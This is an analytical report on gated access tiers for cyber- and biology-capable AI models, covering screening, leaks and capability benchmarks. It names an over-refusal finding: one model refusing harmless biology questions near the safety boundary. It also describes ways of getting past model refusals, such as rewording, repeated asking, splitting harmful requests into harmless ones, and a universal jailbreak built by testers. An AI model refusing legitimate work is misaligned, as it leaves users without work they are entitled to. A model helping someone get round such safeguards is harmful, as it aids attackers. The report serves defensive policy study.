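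GPT-6 Cyber differs from the early variants in two ways. OpenAI says that it outperforms the general-purpose Astra on most cyber tasks, so the top tier now has both the more permissive model and the more capable one. OpenAI also says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. This should reduce accidents in which an agent enters the wrong system, but it does much less to stop a malicious user, because that user sets the scope.

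Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that when OpenAI released Astra in September, it did not make all of the model's cyber abilities available to everyone. In November, OpenAI was still testing Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue and was opening the test to more organisations and individual researchers.

### Google and the developers of open weights

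Google launched its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) describes it as a limited programme for governments and trusted partners. Some partners get Google's Gemini for cyber models, which they can also use inside CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs software flaws.

Google has since begun releasing its strongest general models through Fairwind first as well. Zorz (2026) reported in October, in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, that trusted defenders would get Argon first, without cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get access later. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Carbon also went to vetted defenders first. For these models, part of the tier's value to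 defenders is early access, which no longer helps them once everyone else has access.

Because the guardrails are off, Google relies heavily on rules. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may simulate attacks with authorisation, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, but only for defensive or academic purposes. They may give access only to their own security staff, must track who uses it, and may not share or resell it. These rules resemble what Anthropic allows in its two lower tiers. But a Fairwind partner who broke them with Argon would face fewer technical obstacles than a member of Anthropic's programme, because that programme's classifiers still block some requests.

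Developers that publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta with Llama 2, cannot limit the public to a more restricted version. Anyone with the hardware and skill can use the least restricted tier of these models.

### Tiers for biology

Anthropic's classifiers used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic broadened them for Fable 5 because it was concerned that well-funded malicious actors might use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. For biology, the announcement had no equivalent of the four cyber categories, only a broad fallback that Anthropic said it hoped to narrow.

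This hindered legitimate science. Anthropic's own protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster, but most biologists who used Fable 5 at launch could not get that help. Approved researchers can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic originally planned to start with a small number of people from a range of organisations. OpenAI also has a restricted model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind.

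The table compares the main tiers of 2026.

| Company | Tier | Models | Safeguards removed | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public | Fable 5.2 | None | General public |
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Cyber safeguards (Mythos 5) | Maintainers of critical software and infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Blocks on investigating attacks, analysing malware and checking flaws | Security teams, maintainers, individual researchers |
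| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Same as Defense Access | Also blocks on penetration testing, exploits and offensive tools | Testing firms and in-house red teams |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Same as Defense Access | Also blocks on testing critical systems and on the most severe techniques | Teams authorised to attack critical systems |
| Anthropic | Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 | Biology and chemistry safeguards, under the June plan | Vetted life scientists |
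| OpenAI | Public | GPT-6 Astra | None | General public |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber (February to August) | GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 | Some classifier blocks | Verified defenders |
| OpenAI | Highest levels of Trusted Access (April to August) | GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Also some trained refusals | Selected security firms, researchers and infrastructure defenders |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra in testing | Outer safeguards on security requests | Most defenders |
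| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Cyber | Also many trained refusals | Vulnerability researchers and red teams |
| Google | Fairwind Program | Gemini for cyber, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Cyber guardrails (Argon) | Governments, essential services, trusted partners |

The companies use different terms to describe what they remove. Anthropic lists activities, OpenAI names layers of protection, and Google says that the guardrails are off. The wording alone doesn't show that Fairwind is riskier than Red Team Access, or that Daybreak Blue is about as risky as Defense Access.

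### The dispute over how many people should have access

OpenAI has argued for wide access from the start. In its April statement, it said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as verified identity, and to automate the checks over time, so that a small organisation could qualify as readily as a large one. It also argued that risk depends on the user and the purpose as well as the model. In its February announcement, it argued for moving quickly because other developers would soon offer many capable models, some with open weights. Waiting would put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers could get such tools anyway.

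The price of access can exclude defenders as effectively as vetting. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic made the case for starting small with Mythos Preview, which it gave to roughly 50 partners in April and about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries in June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Letting more people find flaws does not help much if nobody has time to fix them, and a backlog of known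 but unfixed flaws is itself dangerous.

The two companies agree on more than this suggests. Anthropic also expected rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need access. It concluded that the most important software should be secured first, while OpenAI concluded that as many defenders as possible should start at once. Which is right depends largely on how well the vetting works and how soon attackers can get equivalent tools elsewhere. If vetting lets attackers through, wide access gives them the tools early. But if they can get equivalent tools elsewhere within months, a narrow start leaves most defenders unprepared.

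In practice the companies' approaches have also become more alike. OpenAI released its strongest variants to about 30 partners in June and to a handful of customers in November, much like Glasswing. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts individuals and has no default cap on users. Both companies now offer fairly broad access for defensive work and narrow access for attacks, and they now disagree mostly about how fast to widen the narrow access.

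Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* raises a different objection to both companies' tiers, which is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed to a commercial motive, since selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

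Access to restricted models could be a large advantage. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for more than five times as many flaws in Linux, the operating system on many servers, as researchers in a July study did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets. Its own scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, while outside security firms need Anthropic's permission to build products on the same models. That restriction has a sound safety rationale, but it also favours Anthropic.

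OpenAI's objective criteria make it harder to favour a friend or a large customer, and they give a rejected applicant a basis for contesting the decision. But OpenAI still writes the criteria and decides which model each tier gets.

The US government also helps decide who gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the government. In June the government ordered a halt to all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public version as well as the vetted one. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

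## How applicants are screened and how access leaks

A vetted tier depends on admitting the right people and keeping others from getting in through them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published entry requirements are fairly strict about applicants' identity and account security, but they can do much less to establish what applicants intend.

### Applying to Anthropic's programme

An applicant to the Cyber Verification Program first chooses to verify as an individual or an organisation. An individual needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies on everyone's behalf. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, the lowest tier, within two days.

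Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks, requires evidence that the applicant already does this work. A testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's in-house team has to show more:

- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year
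- the team's name, its lead and its rough size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of skill, such as offensive security certifications or a redacted test report

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, for example in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower. Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they have permission to test critical systems, and must list the work that Red Team Access doesn't let them do. These reviews have no target time.

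Applicants also have to secure their accounts. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will need phishing-resistant authentication, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. The two upper tiers already require phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts, company-controlled devices, controls on outbound network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

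Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. But for other rules, such as background checks, Anthropic seems to rely largely on the organisation's own assurance that it complies.

Red Team Access has 75 seats and Specialized Access has 25, all reserved for the team named in the application. In the console, every administrator uses a seat, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Defense Access is looser, since on a Team plan it applies to every user, including those who do no security work.

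After admitting members, Anthropic relies on records of what they do. Hawley reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly because some attacks and jailbreaks become visible only across several requests. Anthropic said it would not train models on this data. Organisations in the cyber programme that are exempt from retention get reduced safeguards with less oversight than other members.

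Anthropic is working on a way around this conflict between privacy and monitoring. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The system was not yet generally available in October.

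### How OpenAI's checks compare

OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity verification, legal attestations (formal declarations by the applicant), limits on approved uses, account security and monitoring. If an attestation turns out to be false, OpenAI has clear grounds to close the account, but a criminal can sign one as easily as anyone else.

Since 1 September 2026, every individual account in OpenAI's Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in, so a stolen password alone is of little use. Anthropic planned to accept weaker kinds of authentication in its lowest tier until mid-December.

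The companies differ more over individuals. OpenAI offers both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red to approved individuals as well as organisations, while Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access. Anthropic's rule probably makes the upper tiers safer per user, because an organisation can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose, but it also excludes skilled people who work alone from those tiers.

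### A worked example of screening

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are malicious. The check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and, by mistake, 5% of the legitimate ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

Of the 100 malicious applicants, the check rejects 95 and admits 5. Of the 9,900 legitimate applicants, it rejects 495 and admits 9,405. The check therefore cuts the malicious share from 1% of applicants to about 0.05% of members, or one in 1,882. However, about five in six of the 590 people it rejects are legitimate.

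The result depends heavily on the assumed number of malicious applicants. The table varies only that number and keeps the check and the total of 10,000 applicants fixed.

| Malicious applicants | Malicious admitted | Legitimate admitted | Legitimate turned away | Malicious share of those turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 on average | about 9,490 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 9,405 | 495 | 16% |
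| 1,000 | 50 | 8,550 | 450 | 68% |

With 10 malicious applicants, the check turns away about 50 legitimate people for each malicious one it stops. With 1,000, it stops about two malicious applicants for each legitimate one it turns away, but it also admits 50 malicious ones. The check's error rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to tell which situation a programme is in.

Nobody knows well what share of applicants are malicious. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic report by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. The count shows that malicious users exist, but it can't be turned into a share of applicants. It includes only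 accounts that Anthropic caught, and most people who misuse an ordinary account may never apply to a vetted programme, while others may apply precisely because the public tier refuses them.

The 95% rejection rate is also hard to measure, because a company can't count the malicious applicants it admitted unless they later do something it notices. The rate may also differ widely between types of attacker. Suppose 90 of 100 malicious applicants are opportunists with forged papers and 10 are professionals who can set up a real company and hire certified testers. A check that stops all the opportunists and half the professionals still rejects 95%, but the five it admits are all professionals. In the worst case, those five could do far more harm than five picked at random from the 100.

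Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who sent the wrong document. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval each time, 14 attempts would give them a better-than-even chance of getting in. The attempts are not really independent, because a reviewer can compare a new application with the old one, but this works only if the applicant reapplies under the same name.

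### Checking identity and checking intent

A passport shows who an applicant is, and a certification shows that they have passed an exam in breaking into systems, a skill also useful to attackers, but neither shows how they will use the model after they get access. Some applicants with valid documents will be malicious from the start, and others will become so after being fired or bribed.

Identity checks still help, mostly because a person who has given their name has more to lose. They also help investigators after an incident. Beyond these checks, a company has to watch how people behave.

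Other industries have more experience screening customers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, compares access to dual-use AI with banking and gene synthesis. US law requires banks to form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. Banks also check lists of suspected terrorists and investigate high-risk customers more closely, for instance by finding out who really owns a company. They monitor accounts for abrupt changes in activity, new owners or connections from high-risk countries. The paper suggests that AI developers could take similar steps and also review an applicant's past requests before granting access.

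For gene synthesis, the paper cites a US framework that recommends companies screen each order against known pathogens and verify that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. The order itself provides useful evidence because companies can check whether the sequence resembles a controlled pathogen. Cybersecurity requests, such as the security engineer's request for an exploit, rarely contain such clear evidence.

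People can divide a harmful project into requests that look harmless, much as some bank customers split up large sums to avoid being reported. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so these customers spread the money across days or accounts. Lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. An AI company can't outlaw the splitting of requests, so it can only look for the pattern and close the account.

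### Matching the check to the content

The cyber programmes mostly check a person once and then unlock a whole group of activities. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed tying each check to a category of content instead. Experts would divide a field's knowledge into categories by risk, and the company would choose a check for each one. When the model produced an answer, a classifier would identify its category and look up whether the user had passed the check. If not, the system could refuse and name the check needed. In doubtful cases it could answer but keep a more detailed log.

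Wybitul gives an example from pathogen biology in which anyone can access basic knowledge, users must pass an ID check to get gene-editing protocols, and they need a biosafety certification to ask about the surface proteins of viruses. Existing services can do the ID check for less than $2 per user.

The case for verification is strongest for requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users who can verify are better off, and those who don't want to verify lose nothing. Safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough, but that is very uncertain when the check covers identity and qualifications better than intent.

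Questions that models now answer freely are a harder case. Wybitul wants to put some of them behind a check, because attackers can break a forbidden question into several mundane ones. Legitimate users would then have to pass a check to get answers they already receive. Wybitul estimated that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average across all users, however, and the requirement could affect most of a virologist's queries.

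The proposal has not been tested. Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that people also need for harmless work, and that classifiers will make mistakes. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first step, deciding what belongs in each category, and tests how models respond to prompts from each one. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three sets. The first set has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to discuss with practically everyone. The second has 149 prompts on dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss under institutional oversight. Models should always answer the remaining 144, which cover ordinary biology and include harmless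 questions close to the boundary.

Each of 52 models from ten developers received every prompt ten times. On the two restricted sets combined, refusal rates ran from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, whereas most models answered more than 98%. Its wrongful refusals clustered near the boundary, which is roughly where a trusted-access programme could help most, by letting strict models answer legitimate specialists.

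The same results show the limits of any one company's programme, because a person who fails its check can ask another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. The test did not assess whether the answers were correct or useful, and a weaker model may answer badly. Marshall and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on access to information. GPT-5.5's behaviour also changed quickly, from refusing 67.2% of the restricted prompts in May to refusing 52.3% in July.

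Marshall and colleagues list several obstacles to giving verified scientists their own tier, none of which is specific to biology. Scientists may share credentials, and impostors may pose as scientists. Institutions differ in how they oversee research and how closely they can monitor it, so one university's approval may be much less reliable than another's. They also point out that intent is harder to verify than identity.

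### How access reaches other people

Even a perfect check covers only the person who applied. Access can still leak when a thief takes over an account, a member lends a login to a colleague or sells access, or an insider uses legitimate access for someone else's purposes. Account protections such as hardware keys work mainly against thieves. They don't stop a member from handing over the key or typing in a friend's requests.

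Monitoring is the main defence against sharing and resale. An account that suddenly runs at all hours or from several countries stands out, but an insider who works normal hours from a company laptop is much harder to spot. The Google DeepMind paper also recommends penalising members who let unauthorised people in.

Seat limits help by reducing the number of people who could leak access. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 25 then has about a 2.5% chance of at least one leak, and a team of 75 about 7%. Among 3,000 people the chance is 95%, so leaks can still be likely across a programme made up of many small, careful teams.

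In the best-known case, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted release, on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model since that day and still had access. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

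Many outlets carried this story, but they were mostly repeating Bloomberg, which relied on one unnamed person and on documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Outsiders probably did use the model. The reports don't mention stolen weights, so Anthropic should have been able to cut off their access.

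The group reportedly got access through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so stricter vetting of the customers in Project Glasswing would not have prevented it. Tech Brew (2026) questioned how effective the limited rollout was, and noted that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access. This is plausible and fits the arithmetic above. He also concluded that China must already have the model, which is a guess. The group that gained access included a contractor, so its success is weak evidence of what an outside attacker could do, although a state could presumably recruit a contractor too.

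Resale is harder to document. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC linked the low cost of these attacks to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A buyer who goes through a reseller bypasses the AI company's checks, and the company sees only the reseller's account.

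The warning shows that attackers obtain hosted models indirectly, but not that they obtain the vetted tiers. The resellers may deal mostly in ordinary accounts. The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new kind of capability. Much of this activity might therefore have happened without access to the strongest models. Models aren't the only tools that leak, since developers originally built the frameworks for authorised red teams.

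### Applicants without an institution behind them

Checks that rely on registries, certificates and employers are hardest on people who have none of these, however good they are at the work. Such people would be overrepresented among the 495 legitimate applicants turned away in the example.

A freelancer who tests websites for small businesses would have to apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as a firm, because it is closed to individuals. One recent CVE credit in the firm's name could be enough evidence. Without that or an accreditation, the firm needs to have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and provide a client reference or similar proof of recent work. The two-tester requirement rules out a one-person business.

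Defense Access is easier to get. Individuals can apply with an ordinary paid subscription. They may look for flaws and report them on their own behalf, but need separate approval to serve clients. An organisation that qualifies only for a lower tier than it applied for gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application.

An applicant's country matters as well as their employment. Wybitul warns that a scheme based on certifications could exclude researchers in places where those certifications don't exist, and suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing such cases by hand. Manual review would be fairer, but reviewers would have less evidence to judge by, and it would cost more than a $2 identity check. In biology, Marshall and colleagues recommend making access conditional on institutional oversight, which would exclude all independent researchers. That probably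 does less harm than a similar rule in security would, since people who do advanced work on viruses usually need a laboratory, while a security researcher may need only a laptop.

OpenAI's rules suit freelancers better, because they can apply for Daybreak Red under their own names. But OpenAI then can't rely on an employer to run a background check, manage the devices or notice that something is wrong. This may be why its hardware-key rule applies to individual accounts.

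## Measuring what each tier lets a user do

How much a tier helps its users depends on how often the model complies with their requests and how well it does the work when it complies. Test scores often combine the two, because a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. The difference matters for misuse risk because a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request or asking again, but neither helps much if the model lacks the skill.

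### Willingness and ability in OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login. Sol scored 1.5% on the public tier and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 95.0% and the earlier variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 57.3%. These scores measure willingness to comply and don't show whether the exploits worked.

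OpenAI's tests of ability had more mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, in which a model turns known flaws into working exploits. It also beat Sol at finding unknown flaws in current open-source software, demonstrating the worst damage those flaws allow, and judging their severity accurately.

But Sol outscored GPT-5.6-Cyber on two other tests. One gives an agent a codebase with a known flaw and awards points for severe findings, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points there because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. That is a drawback for a defender, who has to explain the flaw to whoever will fix it. An attacker doesn't need a polished report, so the lower score gives little reason to think the model is less dangerous.

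The other test was ExploitBench, in which the model must build a full exploit for a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It is harder than ExploitGym because more of the browser's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. With the standard limit of 300 turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result), Sol performed best and used fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer, which may be why the 300-turn limit reduced its performance more.

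Moving from Daybreak Blue to Daybreak Red therefore multiplies the completion rate by almost 50, while ability goes up on some tasks and down on others. Red mostly adds compliance, at least for requests like these. Ranking the tiers by ExploitBench alone would put Red below Blue, and using only the completion rate would make Blue look hardly different from the public tier.

The ExploitBench result also casts doubt on that second conclusion. Sol with Daybreak Blue refused nearly everything in the completion test, but it came top at building V8 exploits, which it could hardly have done if it had refused to build them. Its refusals seem to depend on how suspicious a request looks, and asking for a tool that steals browser cookies looks more suspicious than asking for an exploit in a test environment. The 2.0% completion rate comes from one set of requests, and Blue users can probably get much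 more help with offensive work than it suggests.

Multiplying the compliance rate by the success rate gives a rough estimate of how often a user gets working help. Suppose a model on one tier complies with 2% of harmful requests and succeeds at 60% of those it attempts, while a variant on another tier complies with 95% and succeeds at 50%. (The success rates are invented.) The user gets working help on 1.2% of requests from the first model and 47.5% from the variant, which is about 40 times as often even though the variant succeeds at fewer of the requests it attempts.

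This calculation treats each request as a single try, so it understates what a user can get from a model that refuses inconsistently. If a model refused half the time at random, someone who asked five times would have a 97% chance of at least one answer. The calculation also assumes that the model would do as well on the requests it refuses as on those it answers, but the refused requests may be harder.

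### Scores with and without safeguards

A company can run the same test with a model's safeguards on or off. The score with safeguards on is closer to what an ordinary user gets from the model. The score with them off shows what a vetted user may get, and what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed.

Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks when Anthropic ran its cyber tests in June with the classifiers on. For these tests, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. A real user would have received Opus 4.8's answers to those requests, so the public tier's practical score was probably above zero. A determined attacker would also have tried rewording the requests. The result shows that the classifiers recognise straightforward attack requests, but it is not an estimate of what a skilled attacker could get from Fable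 5.

The safeguards made little difference on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

Anthropic's November results for cybersecurity and protein design include scores only for models with fewer safeguards or none. One of these models is Opus 5.5, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

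| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (offensive security) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Protein design within 24 hours | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Opus 5.5 without safeguards beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, so the name of a tier or model class doesn't determine its capability. On these tests, a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards from the public Opus 5.5 would give an attacker a stronger tool than a stolen Mythos 5.1 account. Defense Access includes both models, so anyone assessing it should judge it by the strongest model its members can choose.

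In the same results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61% on CyScenarioBench, just below Mythos 5.1. The two scores aren't directly comparable because, according to a note under the table, "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks." The gap could just as easily come from harder tasks as from a weaker model. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is more reliable, since both are Anthropic models and were presumably tested on the same tasks.

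Better tests can make the scores more realistic. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, the firm's newer set of tests, which uses real off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws and gives the model no hint about where to look. But to compare companies, somebody still has to give all their models the same tasks and the same budget.

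### Comparison with models that anyone can use

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such comparisons. In spring 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, AISI found that a model OpenAI was already selling to the public, GPT-5.5, performed about as well on expert-level security tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, solved 52.4%.

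AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few to tell which model is better, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

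GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on AISI's cyber tests, but the scores don't measure how freely the public could use that ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI stressed this limit, saying its controlled tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. GPT-5.5's public version had safeguards, although AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected, and The Decoder went further, suggesting that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. The similar scores weaken the case for restricting Mythos Preview, but how much depends on how well GPT-5.5's safeguards held up.

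Safeguards matter much less in comparisons with open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. It matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on 70 short tasks and up to 7 months behind on simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

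The baseline should also include cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model about 45 times as often. For easy tasks, this price difference may matter more than a few months' lead in ability.

The gap looked large again later that month in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British institute and its US counterpart tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It produced full exploits for none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while those US models averaged 20. Still, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from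 attempting attacks.

The institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, as they should when measuring ability. They therefore compared Kimi K3, which anyone can use, with versions of the US models that the public can't use. Kimi K3 might have been more useful to an attacker than the public versions of the US models, because it would have attempted tasks that their safeguards would block.

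By December an open-weight model had caught up with a restricted one at attacking simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as capable as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Kimi did not refuse any requests, AISI did not need to jailbreak it, and each successful attack cost about $42.

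There were few runs, and the networks had no human defenders. In June, a stolen Mythos 5 account gave its holder abilities that no downloadable model had. But if the result is roughly right, by the end of November an attacker could have gotten much the same abilities on tasks like these by downloading Kimi instead of stealing an account.

The strongest closed models had meanwhile moved further ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions, but it suggests that a tier offering Astra with few safeguards now gives far more uplift than one offering Mythos 5. This lead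 may not last long either, as Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

### What uplift studies add to benchmarks

A controlled uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without access, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Benchmarks usually test a model by itself, so they miss things that this comparison captures, such as whether users ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and can carry out good advice.

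In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a study in cybersecurity. They recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant. The assistant was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running a DeepSeek model. Each participant spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a company network. Experts scored every confirmed finding from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a system.

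| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so a few unusually high scorers can't explain the difference. But the highest score, 158, came from someone without AI.

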